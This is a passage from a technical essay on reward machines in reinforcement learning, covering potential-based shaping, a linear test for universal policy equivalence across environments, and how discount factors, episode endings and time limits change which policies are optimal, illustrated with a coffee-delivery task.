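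Events that never appear in the data are a bigger problem. If a side door lets the agent reach the office without coffee in one run out of 1,000, there is about a 37% chance that a sample of 1,000 runs won't include that event. A rewritten machine that gives a reward of a million for it would then look equivalent to A in the sample, but its optimal policies could be different. Arbitrary rewards on impossible labels are safe only if the labels are known to be impossible, for example from the floor plan.

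Redistribution has the same weakness. Suppose an engineer estimates that a coffee machine works 50% of the time when the true figure is 52%. If the reward is 0.3 when the machine works and −0.3 when it doesn't, the expected bonus per attempt is 0.012 instead of 0, which will rarely matter. With rewards of 3,000 and −3,000, it is 120, far more than the delivery is worth. Exact equivalence by redistribution therefore fails if the estimate is even slightly off, but limiting the size of the rewards makes it possible to bound the loss even with estimated probabilities.

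## Deciding policy equivalence for every environment at once

An engineer may have to rewrite a reward machine before knowing which building the agent will work in. Solving the joint product compares two machines in only one environment, and Shehab and colleagues also define policy equivalence for a single environment. Skalse and Abate find the same limit for reward functions inferred from behaviour, which are good enough in the environment where they were learned but are not guaranteed to transfer to a new one.

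Universal policy equivalence requires two reward machines to have the same optimal policies in every environment over the same labels, for a stated γ. A single system of linear equations over the nodes of the two machines can decide this, without checking the infinitely many environments one by one.

### Why shaping is the only safe addition

Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse in 1999, which *Robusta* (2021) restates. If an added reward F does not have the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), then for some transition probabilities and some reward function R, no policy optimal under R + F is optimal under R.

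The difference between machines C and A is an F of this kind. It gives 0.45 for picking up coffee and −0.5 for delivering it. Suppose someone adds it to a machine that has the same nodes and arrows and does nothing but charge 0.1 for the coffee. These are the returns in E1 for γ = 0.9:

| Corridor | Charge alone | Charge plus F |
|---|---|---|
| X | −0.100 | 0.156 |
| Y | −0.066 | 0.055 |

With only the charge, the agent should enter Y to delay it. With F added, the agent should enter X, so the two machines share no optimal policy.

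The 1999 theorem assumes that nothing is known about the environment, so any action might lead from any state to any other. People usually know more. In a grid of rooms, for example, the agent can't jump from one end to the other, even if nobody knows yet where the walls are. In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave describe such partial knowledge with a transition graph, which lists the moves (s, a, s′) that might be possible. An environment is compatible with the graph if it gives every unlisted move probability zero. It may also rule out some listed moves.

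F is conservative if any two infinite runs from the same state have the same return under F. The name comes from physics, where the work done by a conservative force depends only on where a path starts and ends. Any conservative F is potential-based shaping, where the potential Φ(s) of a state s is minus the return under F of any infinite run from s. For a move from s to s′, the return from s equals F(s, a, s′) plus γ times the return from s′, so −Φ(s) = F(s, a, s′) − γΦ(s′). Rearranging gives F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

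Their Theorem 3 needs one condition on the graph, which they call distinguishing actions. Whenever the graph allows moves from s to two different states s′ and s″, it must allow them under two different actions. Some compatible environment then lets the agent choose between s′ and s″. Under this condition, adding F preserves the optimal policies for every base reward in every compatible environment exactly when F is conservative. The proof that F must be conservative goes as follows:

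1. Let the base reward be zero everywhere. Every policy is then optimal, so every policy must also be optimal under F alone.
2. F can't depend on which action the agent uses to get from s to s′. Otherwise, in an environment where two actions both lead to s′ with certainty, one of them would be better.
3. Take any two infinite runs from the same state, and choose an environment in which each action along them leads to the next state with certainty. If the runs use one action to go from the same state to two different states, replace it in one of them by a distinguishing action. By step 2, this doesn't change the return under F.
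4. Following either run is optimal, so both have the optimal return, and the two returns are equal.

Without this condition, F can leave every decision unchanged and still not be conservative. For example, suppose every run begins with a coin toss that the agent can't influence and never returns to. F could give 5 for heads and 0 for tails.

We can treat a reward machine as a transition graph, with its nodes as states and its labels as actions. Each label leads from a node to exactly one next node, so reaching different next nodes requires different labels. The graph therefore has distinguishing actions. It also has only one compatible set of transition probabilities, in which the agent can produce any label. By Theorem 3, if a term on the machine's arrows preserves the optimal policies in this graph for every base reward on the same arrows, it must be a shaping term.

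### One fixed pair of machines

Both theorems let the base reward vary. When someone compares two given machines, the base reward is fixed and only the environment varies, so the theorems don't settle the question.

Doubling the rewards of A shows the difference. A and its double have the same optimal policies in every environment, but the added reward F equals A, which isn't shaping. Adding the same F to a machine that gives −0.5 for a delivery turns the penalty into a reward of 0.5, which can change the optimal policies.

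For a fixed pair of machines, checking the environment in which the agent produces its own labels is no longer enough. In that environment, the best plan under both A and C is coffee at once and the office at the next step, which is worth 0.9 under either machine. A and C have the same optimal policies there and in E1, but not in E2.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) calls two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a positive factor and shaping with a bounded potential. As the paper states, equivalent functions induce the same optimal policies for all transition probabilities and starting distributions. But if the states and actions are fixed, two functions can induce the same optimal policies in all these cases without being equivalent. For example, an environment may have a single state and three actions that all lead back to it. The actions give rewards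 of 2, 1 and 0 under one function and 2, 0.5 and 0 under another. Only one set of transition probabilities is possible, and the first action is best under both functions. Shaping would add the same constant to all three rewards, so no combination of shaping and scaling turns one function into the other.

Reward machines avoid this problem because they read labels. The environment can have any number of states and actions, as long as both machines can read its labels.

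### Deriving the condition for a fixed pair

No proof for reward machines appears to be in print, so the argument below is derived from known results. It assumes that every label sequence is possible in some environment, that γ is the same for both machines and lies strictly between 0 and 1, and that the first machine, M, gives different returns for at least two sequences. G_M(λ) is the return that M gives for an infinite label sequence λ. A lottery is a probability distribution over finitely many such sequences.

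**Choices between lotteries.** For any two lotteries P and Q, there is an environment whose only decision is between them. The first action picks P or Q, the environment then picks a corridor at random with that lottery's probabilities, and the labels along the corridor form one sequence. The environment is finite only if each sequence eventually repeats, as the corridors X and Y do when they end in n forever. If M and a second machine N have the same optimal policies in all these environments, they rank every pair of lotteries the same way, including ties.

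**From rankings to a straight line.** Von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected-utility theorem states that two functions whose expected values rank all lotteries alike are positive affine functions of each other. Here this means

G_N(λ) = a · G_M(λ) + b, with a > 0.

To see why, suppose one sequence has a high return under M and another has a low return. Any third sequence whose return lies between them has the same expected return under M as some lottery over the two. It must also match that lottery under N, which fixes its return under N. If its return under M lies outside the range, the same argument works with the roles exchanged.

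In the delivery task, a lottery gives corridor Z with probability 0.9 and no delivery at all with probability 0.1. Under A, corridor X and this lottery are both worth 0.387, and they also tie under B. Under C, corridor X is worth 0.644 and the lottery only 0.9 · 0.510 = 0.459, so no straight line can relate C's returns to A's.

**From the straight line to a potential.** Subtract a times M's rewards from N's rewards. What remains has the same return, b, for every label sequence. Suppose a sequence of k labels leads the machines to the node pair (u, v). The remaining rewards on those k labels are already fixed, so the return from (u, v) onwards must be the same for every continuation. Call this return D(u, v), and set Φ(u, v) = −D(u, v). If label ℓ leads to the pair (u′, v′), then D(u, v) is the remaining reward for ℓ plus γD(u′, v′). In terms of the potential,

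r_N(v, ℓ) − a · r_M(u, ℓ) = γΦ(u′, v′) − Φ(u, v),

where r_M and r_N are the rewards that the two machines give. This is the same construction that Jenner and colleagues use for conservative rewards.

The converse is already known. If a positive scale factor a and a potential Φ satisfy this equation at every reachable pair and for every label, then N is a scaled and shaped version of M in every joint product, so both have the same optimal policies in every environment.

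Skalse and colleagues prove a closely related result for a single environment (Theorem 3.12). If two reward functions give the same preferences over all lotteries of that environment's runs, they differ only by positive scaling, by shaping with equal potentials at all starting states, and by rewards on transitions that no run reaches. Their proof also relies on von Neumann and Morgenstern. But the agent's behaviour in one environment reveals few of these preferences, because the agent can't choose between arbitrary lotteries there. Universal equivalence compares policies across all environments, which together offer the missing choices.

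The straight line also means that every policy's expected return under N is a times its expected return under M, plus b, so universally equivalent machines rank all policies in the same order. Two machines that merely have the same optimal policies in a single environment may still rank the other policies differently.

The condition for ranking all policies alike is also looser in a single environment. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), two reward functions give the same ranking exactly when they differ only by shaping, positive scaling and S′-redistribution. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also argues that equal rankings imply an affine relation between returns. S′-redistribution depends on particular transition probabilities, so it is no longer allowed when the machines must agree in every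 environment.

### The linear test

To test two machines, we find all the node pairs that some label sequence can reach, as in the pair search for output equivalence, and write the equation above for each pair and label. The unknowns are a and one potential per pair. The machines are universally policy-equivalent if the equations have a solution with a > 0, which we can check with a linear program that maximises a subject to the equations.

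For two machines with n and m nodes and k labels, there are at most nm + 1 unknowns and knm equations. Two four-node machines with three labels need at most 17 unknowns and 48 equations, regardless of how many rooms the office has. All the constraints except a > 0 are equations, so ordinary elimination also works.

A, B and C share their arrows, so each comparison involves only three pairs. With Φ0, Φ1 and Φ2 for their potentials and γ = 0.9, the equations are:

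| Nodes and label | A against B | A against C |
|---|---|---|
| u0, c | 0.45 = 0.9Φ1 − Φ0 | 0.45 = 0.9Φ1 − Φ0 |
| u0, o or n | 0 = −0.1Φ0 | 0 = −0.1Φ0 |
| u1, c or n | −0.05 = −0.1Φ1 | 0 = −0.1Φ1 |
| u1, o | 0.5 − a = 0.9Φ2 − Φ1 | 0.5 − a = 0.9Φ2 − Φ1 |
| u2, any | 0 = −0.1Φ2 | 0 = −0.1Φ2 |

For B, the loops give Φ0 = 0, Φ1 = 0.5 and Φ2 = 0. The coffee equation then holds because 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.45. The delivery equation gives a = 1. The test recovers the potential the engineer used to build B.

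For C, the loops give Φ0 = Φ1 = 0, which contradicts the coffee equation. The number a appears in none of these equations, so changing the scale can't remove the contradiction. The engineer could repair C by restoring the charge of 0.05 or by removing the coffee bonus. With the bonus removed, the delivery equation gives a = 0.5, and the machine is A at half scale.

Here are the results for some other machines from earlier, each compared with A:

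| Machine | Solution | Universally equivalent to A? |
|---|---|---|
| A with doubled rewards | a = 2, all potentials 0 | yes |
| B with doubled rewards | a = 2, Φ1 = 1, others 0 | yes |
| All rewards zero | a = 0 | no |
| −A, which gives −1 for a delivery | a = −1 | no |
| One node, 1 for every o | none | no |

The one-node machine fails because the label o at u0 requires a potential of −10 while the label n requires 0. In E1 it leads to the same behaviour as A, but in other environments it would reward the agent for arriving at the office without coffee, and again for every return visit.

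If M gives the same return for every sequence, every policy is optimal under M in every environment, so N is equivalent to M only if the same is true of N. The equations also cover this case, because they have a solution exactly when N's return is also constant, and a can then be any number.

### How much a failing machine can cost

The test is exact, so it rejects B if someone stores −0.05 as −0.0499. A small change to the linear program gives a bound on the damage. Instead of requiring equality, look for the smallest ε such that, for some scale α ≥ 0 and some potential, every pair and label satisfies

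| α · r_N(v, ℓ) − r_M(u, ℓ) − γΦ(u′, v′) + Φ(u, v) | ≤ ε.

After scaling and shaping, the two machines' rewards differ by at most ε per step, so the general loss bound of 2ε/(1 − γ) holds in every environment.

For the rounded version of B, setting α = 1 and keeping the old potentials gives ε = 0.0001, so the agent can't lose more than 0.002 in any building. For C, the smallest ε is about 0.0237, with α about 1.05, so the loss is at most 0.47. Comparing C's rewards directly with B's gave a bound of 1 on the loss.

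A loss close to 0.47 can really happen. Suppose one corridor has coffee at step 1 and no office, while another has coffee at step 8 and the office at step 9:

| Corridor | Under A | Under C |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee at step 1, no office | 0 | 0.450 |
| Coffee at step 8, office at step 9 | 0.430 | 0.430 |

An agent trained on C picks up the coffee but never delivers it, whereas in E2, C only made the agent one step late.

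### When some sequences are impossible

In the derivation, the environment can produce any label sequence. If the engineer knows that some sequences can't occur, the test is stricter than it needs to be. The engineer can write this knowledge as a small automaton, run it alongside the two machines, and keep only the equations for labels the automaton allows. The potential may then also depend on the automaton's state. The argument about lotteries still works if they are restricted to the allowed sequences.

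For example, the copy of A that also gives 1 for reaching the office without coffee fails the full test. But if every building has coffee on the only way to the office, the test no longer includes the equation for o at u0, and the copy passes with a = 1 and zero potentials.

Even A and C can pass under the right restriction. Suppose that a conveyor belt always carries the agent to the office in exactly nine steps once it has coffee. If the agent gets coffee at step t, the return is 0.9^(t+8) under A and 0.9^(t−1) · (0.45 + 0.5 · 0.9⁹) under C. The return under C is always a times the return under A, with a about 1.66, so A and C agree in every building with such a belt. They disagree in E2 because the walk from coffee to office takes nine steps in X and only four in Z.

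### A standard form for each machine

The linear test compares two machines at a time. To compare many, it is easier to bring each one into a standard form first.

To put reward machines in standard form, we choose one label n and shape each machine's rewards using the potential g(u), the return from node u if every label from then on is n. The new reward for n at u is r(u, n) + γg(next node) − g(u), which is zero at every node by the definition of g. We then divide all the machine's rewards by the largest absolute reward on any arrow it can reach, unless all of them are zero. Two machines are universally policy-equivalent exactly when their standard forms are output-equivalent. This follows from the derivation above, because the return D(u, v) is the same for every continuation, including the one that consists only of n.

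Machine A is already in standard form. For B, repeating n at u1 gives a reward of −0.05 per step, so g(u1) = −0.05/0.1 = −0.5. The reward for coffee becomes 0.45 − 0.45 = 0 and the reward for delivery becomes 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so B's standard form is A. C already gives 0 for n everywhere, and dividing by 0.5 gives 0.9 for coffee and 1 for delivery. The fast methods for output equivalence can now compare the standard forms in time nearly proportional to k(n + m).

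The standard form also makes it possible to find the smallest universally equivalent machine. For example, the copy of A with nodes u1a and u1b, shaped with potentials of 0.5 and 0.3, has rewards that alternate while the agent carries coffee, so partition refinement can't merge the two nodes. In standard form the alternation disappears, the nodes merge, and the result is A. Minimisation algorithms for weighted automata similarly shift weights along the arrows before merging states, a step called weight pushing.

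Jenner and colleagues propose another standard form for a reward function, the shaped version with the smallest weighted sum of squared rewards. This version is unique on a given transition graph, but it depends on the graph. With equal weights, A and its copy with the doubled node get different standard forms, because the copy counts the rewards at u1 twice. To compare machines with different nodes this way, one would first have to put them on the same graph, such as the graph of their node pairs.

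### Discounted-sum automata

Automata theorists study a closely related problem. A discounted-sum automaton assigns each word the discounted sum of the weights along its path. A reward machine is a deterministic automaton of this kind, with labels as letters, rewards as weights and the return as the value of the word.

Two such automata are equivalent if they assign every word the same value. For deterministic automata on infinite words, this condition is the linear test with a = 1 and a potential of zero at the starting pair. It is therefore stricter than universal policy equivalence, which also allows the values to differ in scale and by a constant.

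Requiring equal discounted sums is stricter still for finite words. If two machines give the same discounted sum for every finite sequence, they also give the same last reward, because the discounted last reward is the sum for the whole sequence minus the sum for all labels but the last. So equivalence on finite words is the same as output equivalence. *Exact and Approximate Determinization of Discounted-Sum Automata* (2014) proves that equivalence on finite words implies equivalence on infinite words, and gives two automata that are equivalent on infinite words but not on finite ones. A and B are another such pair, because they give the same sum for every infinite sequence but different sums for the one-letter word c.

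The problem becomes much harder when an automaton is nondeterministic, because a word can then have several paths, and its value is the smallest sum among them. *On the Comparison of Discounted-Sum Automata with Multiple Discount Factors* (2023) reports that equivalence was known to be decidable if both automata have the same whole-number discount factor. In this literature the factor divides the weights, so 2 corresponds to γ = 0.5, and 10/9 corresponds to γ = 0.9. The paper lists decidability as open for two nondeterministic automata with a fractional factor like 10/9. It gives an algorithm for comparing a nondeterministic automaton with a deterministic one when each has a single rational factor. That algorithm would cover comparing A with a nondeterministic machine, as long as the values of the words have to match exactly.

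## How the discount factor and the end of an episode change the answer

The linear test assumes one stated discount factor and runs that never end. Either can change after someone has written the machine. Researchers often choose γ somewhat arbitrarily, as *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes, and it can be hard to tell afterwards which value produced a given policy. Training programs tend to stop a run once the task is done or the time is up.

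### A potential built for another discount factor

Suppose an engineer builds shaping rewards for the discount factor γ, and a colleague then trains the agent with γ′. A step from node x to node y still adds γΦ(y) − Φ(x) to the reward, which we can split into two parts:

γΦ(y) − Φ(x) = [γ′Φ(y) − Φ(x)] + (γ − γ′)Φ(y).

The bracketed term is correct shaping for γ′, so it cancels over a run as before. Each step that ends in node y also adds (γ − γ′)Φ(y), which doesn't cancel.

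In machine B, which the engineer built for 0.9, only u1 has a potential, and it is 0.5. With a training discount of 0.99, each step that ends in u1 therefore adds (0.9 − 0.99) · 0.5 = −0.045. In effect, B now charges the agent for carrying coffee. The agent carries it for nine steps in corridor X and for six in Y, which gives these discounted returns in E1:

| Corridor | Return under A | Leftover | Return under B |
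|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9135 | −0.3892 | 0.5243 |
| Y | 0.9044 | −0.2530 | 0.6514 |

X is still better under A, but Y is now better under B. In a larger building, the charge can exceed the value of the delivery. If the office is 20 or more steps from the coffee, the best policy under B is never to pick up coffee, although under A the delivery is still worth 0.82 at the moment of pickup.

With a training discount below 0.9, the leftover is positive and the agent receives a bonus for carrying coffee. At a discount of 0.8, this bonus changes the choice in E2. Under A, Z is better than X (0.168 to 0.134), while under B, X is better than Z (0.351 to 0.228).

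A small mismatch in discount factors may do no harm in a particular environment. B agrees with A in both E1 and E2 for any training discount between about 0.877 and 0.924. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* suggests that nearly equal discount factors should give similar optimal policies, but leaves the analysis to later work. For reward machines, we can already estimate the effect from the general loss bound. At a training discount of 0.905, the leftover is at most 0.0025 per step, so an agent trained on B loses at most 2 · 0.0025/0.095 ≈ 0.053 in any environment.

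A and B are equivalent in every environment only when γ is exactly 0.9. If we leave γ unknown in the linear test, the loop at u1 requires 0.05 = (1 − γ)Φ1 and the coffee arrow requires 0.45 = γΦ1. Dividing the second equation by the first gives γ/(1 − γ) = 9, so γ = 0.9. At any other discount factor, A and B have different optimal policies in some environment. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves a related result for a fixed environment. If actions have any effect on where the agent goes next, then shaping for γ₁ changes the optimal policies of some reward function at a different discount factor γ₂.

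Anyone who still has the potential Φ can easily correct the rewards. With Φ(u1) = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the machine should give 0.495 for coffee, −0.005 for each further step and 0.5 for delivery. Someone who has only the rewards on B's transitions would first have to work out which γ they were meant for.

The same problem affects programs that infer rewards from behaviour. If the assumed discount factors are wrong, the set of rewards that reproduce the observed policies may not contain the true one, according to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024). *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) extends the result to agents that don't discount by powers of a fixed γ. For every reward function, there is another that produces the same behaviour in such an agent but has different optimal policies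 under γ, unless the agent's discounting matches γᵗ for roughly as many steps as the environment has states.

### Equivalence for every discount factor

One could avoid the problem by requiring two machines to have the same optimal policies in every environment and for every γ between 0 and 1, but very few rewrites meet this requirement.

At any single γ, universal policy equivalence of M and N means that G_N(λ) = a · G_M(λ) + b for every infinite label sequence λ. Both a and b could depend on γ. Suppose first that the scale a is fixed. Writing r_M,t(λ) and r_N,t(λ) for the rewards at step t, we get

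Σ γᵗ⁻¹ · [ r_N,t(λ) − a · r_M,t(λ) ] = b(γ).

The right-hand side is the same for every label sequence, so subtracting the equation for a second sequence λ′ leaves a power series in γ that equals zero. A power series that is zero on a whole interval has only zero coefficients. Therefore, r_N,t − a · r_M,t is the same for λ and λ′ at each step t, and can depend on the step number but not on the labels.

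So N's reward is M's reward times a constant, plus an amount that depends only on the step number. For example, N could add 0.1 at every odd step. Since both machines are finite, the sequence of added amounts must eventually repeat. Apart from the scale and these added amounts, the two machines are output-equivalent. Almost all shaping is ruled out, because a potential that cancels at one γ leaves a remainder at another. The exception is adding a constant c to every reward, which counts as shaping for every γ. Its potential is −c/(1 − γ) on all nodes, which changes with γ even though c doesn't.

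If the scale may vary with γ, some less obvious rewrites also qualify. One is a version of A that gives the delivery reward one step late. When the agent reaches the office, this machine outputs 0 and moves to an extra node, then outputs 1 on the next label, whatever it is. Every return is then γ times the return under A, so the optimal policies are the same for every γ and in every environment. The outputs differ, since the sequence c, o earns 1 under A and nothing yet under the late version.

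Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that an observer can sometimes recover rewards up to a constant from the policies of two entropy-regularised agents with the same rewards but different discount factors. This is possible if the environment is what they call value-distinguishing, which means that shaping for one discount factor can equal shaping for the other only when at least one of the two potentials is constant. Most environments in which actions have varied effects should satisfy this condition, because setting the two shaping terms equal gives one equation per state and action, with only two unknowns per state.

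They also describe an exception, similar to the timetable, for environments where the agent moves through groups of states in a fixed order whatever it does. Adding c to the rewards in one group and subtracting c/γ in the next doesn't change its behaviour, because its actions can't affect when these adjustments occur.

### One environment and all discount factors

The requirement is much less strict in a single finite environment. In E1, for example, A and C have the same optimal policies for every γ between 0 and 1. Coffee and delivery both come earlier in the same corridor, and discounting can't make the other corridor better under either machine. At γ = 0.99, C is therefore equivalent to A in E1, although B, the properly shaped machine, is not. In E2, A and C have different optimal policies for every γ.

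More generally, the set of optimal policies can change at only finitely many values of γ. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, go through the classical argument:

1. Fix a policy that takes one definite action in each state. Its values solve the linear equations v = r + γPv, where r lists the expected rewards and P the transition probabilities under that policy.
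2. By Cramer's rule, each value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ.
3. The difference between the values of two policies is then also such a ratio, so it is either zero for every γ or zero at only finitely many.
4. A finite environment has finitely many policies of this kind, so there are finitely many crossing points in total. Between two neighbouring ones, no policy overtakes another.

*Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) states that the range of discount factors splits into finitely many segments, each with its own optimal policy. To compare two machines for all γ, one can merge their lists of crossing points, then test each crossing point and one value inside each resulting segment. In E1, A has no crossing points between 0 and 1, and B has one at about 0.924. The two machines are equivalent below that value but not at or above it. Grand-Clément and Petrik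 mention an older version of the simplex method that finds the segments directly, but without a guarantee on its running time.

Random outcomes can create crossing points even for A. Suppose a shortcut delivers the coffee at step 5 with probability 0.8 and otherwise never delivers it, while a safe route always delivers it at step 10. The returns are 0.8γ⁴ and γ⁹, so the shortcut is better for γ below about 0.956 and the safe route is better above it. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* remarks that the discount factor no longer matters when only a single transition carries a reward. This is true of the corridors but can fail when outcomes are random, as in this example.

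Testing a few values of γ can't replace finding the segments. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that for any list of discount factors, there is an environment with a single decision between two actions whose optimal action switches at exactly those values. One action gives a reward of 1 immediately, and the other leads through a chain of states whose rewards make its return a polynomial in γ that crosses 1 at each value on the list. Two machines could therefore have the same optimal policies at γ = 0.9 and 0.99 but different ones at 0.95.

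There are finitely many crossing points, so the optimal policies no longer change above the last one. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is optimal for every γ close enough to 1. Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite Markov decision process has such a policy. Two machines are equivalent for all γ near 1 exactly when they have the same Blackwell-optimal policies.

To use this, one has to know how close to 1 γ must be. In another of Grand-Clément and Petrik's examples, the only Blackwell-optimal action is optimal from γ = 1/2 upwards, but a second action ties with it at γ = 3/4. Someone who solves the problem at 3/4 might pick the second action, which is not Blackwell-optimal. Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as the point above which every optimal policy is also Blackwell-optimal, which is 3/4 in this case.

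They also prove a very loose upper bound on the Blackwell discount factor. For machine A in E1, which has 22 reachable states, the bound is about 1 − 10⁻⁶⁷⁹, but the true value is 0 because A favours X for every positive γ. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) tighten such bounds in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*. They also cite constructions with n states and random transitions in which 1/(1 − γ) has to reach the order of 2 to the power n/3, or around a million for 60 states, so any bound that holds for all environments must get very close to 1 as n grows.

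Choosing an extremely high γ doesn't solve the problem either. According to *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021), with finite precision, a γ too close to 1 may no longer single out the Blackwell-optimal policies. In E1, the returns of X and Y under A differ by γ⁹(1 − γ). If 1 − γ is 10⁻¹⁷, ordinary floating-point arithmetic rounds γ to exactly 1, so the two corridors tie.

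### When the episode stops at a node

If a run stops after T steps, shaping leaves the term γᵀΦ(last node) in the return, and the agent can often influence where and when the run stops.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which an agent chooses between two goals that both end the episode. Before shaping, the first goal has a reward of 0 and the second has a reward of 100. Their potentials are 1,000 and 10. With shaping, the first goal gives 1,000γ and the second gives 100 + 10γ, so the agent chooses the goal with no original reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

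The same thing can happen in the delivery task. Suppose A has a fourth label, "quit", which leads from u0 or u1 to a new end node and gives a reward of 0. Suppose also that this end node has potential 1 and all other nodes have potential 0. With γ = 0.9, shaping then adds 0.9 · 1 − 0 = 0.9 to the reward for quitting. If the episode ends there, quitting at the first step is worth as much as the fastest delivery, at step 2, and more than any later delivery. In E1, the best delivery is worth only 0.387.

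If the end node instead loops forever, each step there gives a reward of 0.9 · 1 − 1 = −0.1. From the second step on, these penalties total 0.1 · (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.9 after discounting, which exactly cancels the gain. *Calculus on MDPs* treats terminal states as loops of this kind, so its results for endless runs also apply to episodes. But a program that stops the run on arrival leaves out these penalties, so the two descriptions of the task agree only if the loop's reward is zero.

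Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever a run ends. In an earlier thesis, he proposed giving no shaping reward on the last step, but he points out that this fails because the same misleading difference in potential could occur one step earlier. Ng, Harada and Russell left the shaping reward undefined for moves out of a goal state, but the goal's potential also affects the shaping reward for the move into it.

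When the end potential is zero, the last step subtracts the potential of the agent's current node, which takes back any reward given early. In B, quitting with coffee in hand gives a reward of 0.9 · 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, and quitting without coffee gives 0. B stays equivalent to A if the episode ends on delivery, because B's node u2 already has potential zero. The linear test must also require Φ = 0 at every pair of nodes where a run can end, and omit the equations for labels after the end. This assumes that both machines end their runs at the same time.

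If the delivery ends the episode, the version of A that gives its reward one step after the delivery never gives any reward, so every policy becomes optimal.

With several agents, a nonzero potential at an end state can create a new Nash equilibrium, a combination of policies in which no agent gains by changing only its own. Grześ's example is a two-step game with three end states, worth 10, −10 and 9. No equilibrium of the original game leads to the −10 state, but giving that state a large enough potential creates an equilibrium that does.

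Zero is sufficient but not always necessary. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader condition, that the expected value of future shaping rewards must not depend on the agent's next action. Earlier methods meet it by subtracting the total of the agent's bonuses at the last step. On Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very rare rewards, Forbes and colleagues found that none of the earlier methods they tested beat an agent trained on the uncorrected exploration bonus.

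The size of the penalty needed to cancel a bonus may be part of the reason. The penalty has to grow by a factor of 1/γ for every step it is delayed. At γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 0.45 after 1,000 steps takes a penalty of more than 10,000. A potential defined on the nodes of a reward machine avoids this, because the last step never subtracts more than the largest potential.

### Adding a constant to every reward

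If runs never end, adding 0.2 to every reward in A raises every return by the same amount, 2, so the optimal policies don't change.

If the delivery ends the episode, the agent collects the extra 0.2 only until it delivers. A delivery at step t is then worth

0.9ᵗ⁻¹ + 0.2 · (1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9ᵗ⁻¹) = 2 − 0.8 · 0.9ᵗ⁻¹.

This is always less than 2, the return for never delivering, so an agent that can wait will wait forever. In E1, where the agent has to keep walking, it chooses the slower corridor Y, which is worth 1.721, compared with 1.690 for X.

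A constant c smaller than 1/9 would not have changed the ranking of policies. The return for a delivery at step t would be 10c + (1 − 9c) · 0.9ᵗ⁻¹, which is a positive multiple of A's return plus a constant.

By this formula, any negative constant is also safe if only a delivery can end the episode. In the 2018 office task, breaking a decoration ends it too. Subtracting 0.2 from the reward at every step gives a return of −0.2 for breaking a decoration at the first step and about −0.35 for delivering at step 6. Unless the agent can deliver within five steps, it does better to break a decoration as soon as it can.

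Adding a constant c to every reward counts as shaping only if every node has the same nonzero potential, but an end node must have zero potential. Adding c preserves the optimal policies of every machine only if runs never end or all have the same length.

### Time limits

A time limit can stop a run at any node, so any potential can become an end potential. For example, shaping A with Φ(u1) = 2 instead of 0.5 gives a machine that, like B, has the same optimal policies as A in endless runs with γ = 0.9. If every run in E1 stops after ten steps, the agent in X delivers just in time and earns 0.387, while in Y it still holds the coffee when time runs out. A gives no reward in Y, but the shaped machine gives 0.9¹⁰ · 2 ≈ 0.697, so the agent enters Y and never delivers.

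The effect is tiny when the step limit is long and the discount factor is low. After 100 steps, the last potential has a weight of about 0.00003 for γ = 0.9, but still 0.37 for γ = 0.99. Grześ notes that planning programs that look only a fixed number of steps ahead have the same problem, because each simulated run stops at some point.

The remedy is again to set the potential to zero at the last step, but only in the run that stops there. A run that passes through the same node and continues can use the ordinary potential. To distinguish the two cases, a reward machine needs either a label for the timeout or enough nodes to count the steps.

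### Undiscounted tasks and average reward

With γ = 1, returns can grow without limit unless episodes end. If every episode ends at a goal, shaping changes the total reward by Φ(goal) − Φ(start). Grześ shows that the goals may have any potential as long as it is the same for all of them. With γ below 1, a shared positive potential would reward the agent for finishing early.

C, the machine made by deleting B's charge of 0.05, is correct for an undiscounted task. Scaling A by 0.95 and shaping it with Φ(u1) = 0.45 and γ = 1 gives a machine that pays 0.45 for coffee, 0 for each further step and 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5 for delivery, which is C. A and C are equivalent if runs end only at u0 or u2, where the potential is zero. A run that ended at u1 would still earn 0.45 without delivering the coffee.

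This equivalence doesn't hold for discount factors just below 1. In E2, both machines are indifferent between X and Z at γ = 1, but for every smaller γ, A prefers Z and C prefers X. As γ approaches 1, the advantage of the faster delivery and the leftover bonus for carrying coffee shrink at the same rate, but the bonus stays larger.

For tasks that go on forever, one can also maximise the average reward per step. Grand-Clément and Petrik note that rewards collected in a finite time do not affect this average. Every Blackwell-optimal policy maximises the average, though other policies may too. In the original delivery task, the agent delivers at most once, so every policy has an average of 0 under A, and A is equivalent to the all-zero machine by this criterion.

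The comparison becomes informative if the errand repeats. Suppose each delivery puts the agent straight back at the entrance and the machine back at u0. These are the average rewards per step for an agent that always takes the same corridor:

| Corridor | Steps per delivery | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0.100 | 0.055 | 0.095 |
| Y | 11 | 0.091 | 0.064 | 0.086 |
| Z | 9 | 0.111 | 0.089 | 0.106 |

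C ranks the corridors as A does, while B ranks Y above X. For average reward, the shaping term is Φ(next node) − Φ(current node), without a discount factor. Over T steps, these terms sum to the last node's potential minus the first's, and this difference divided by T goes to zero as T grows. Any potential on the nodes therefore preserves the average reward of every policy. Adding a constant to every reward shifts all the averages equally, so it doesn't change how the policies rank.

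## What can still change when the optimal policies do not

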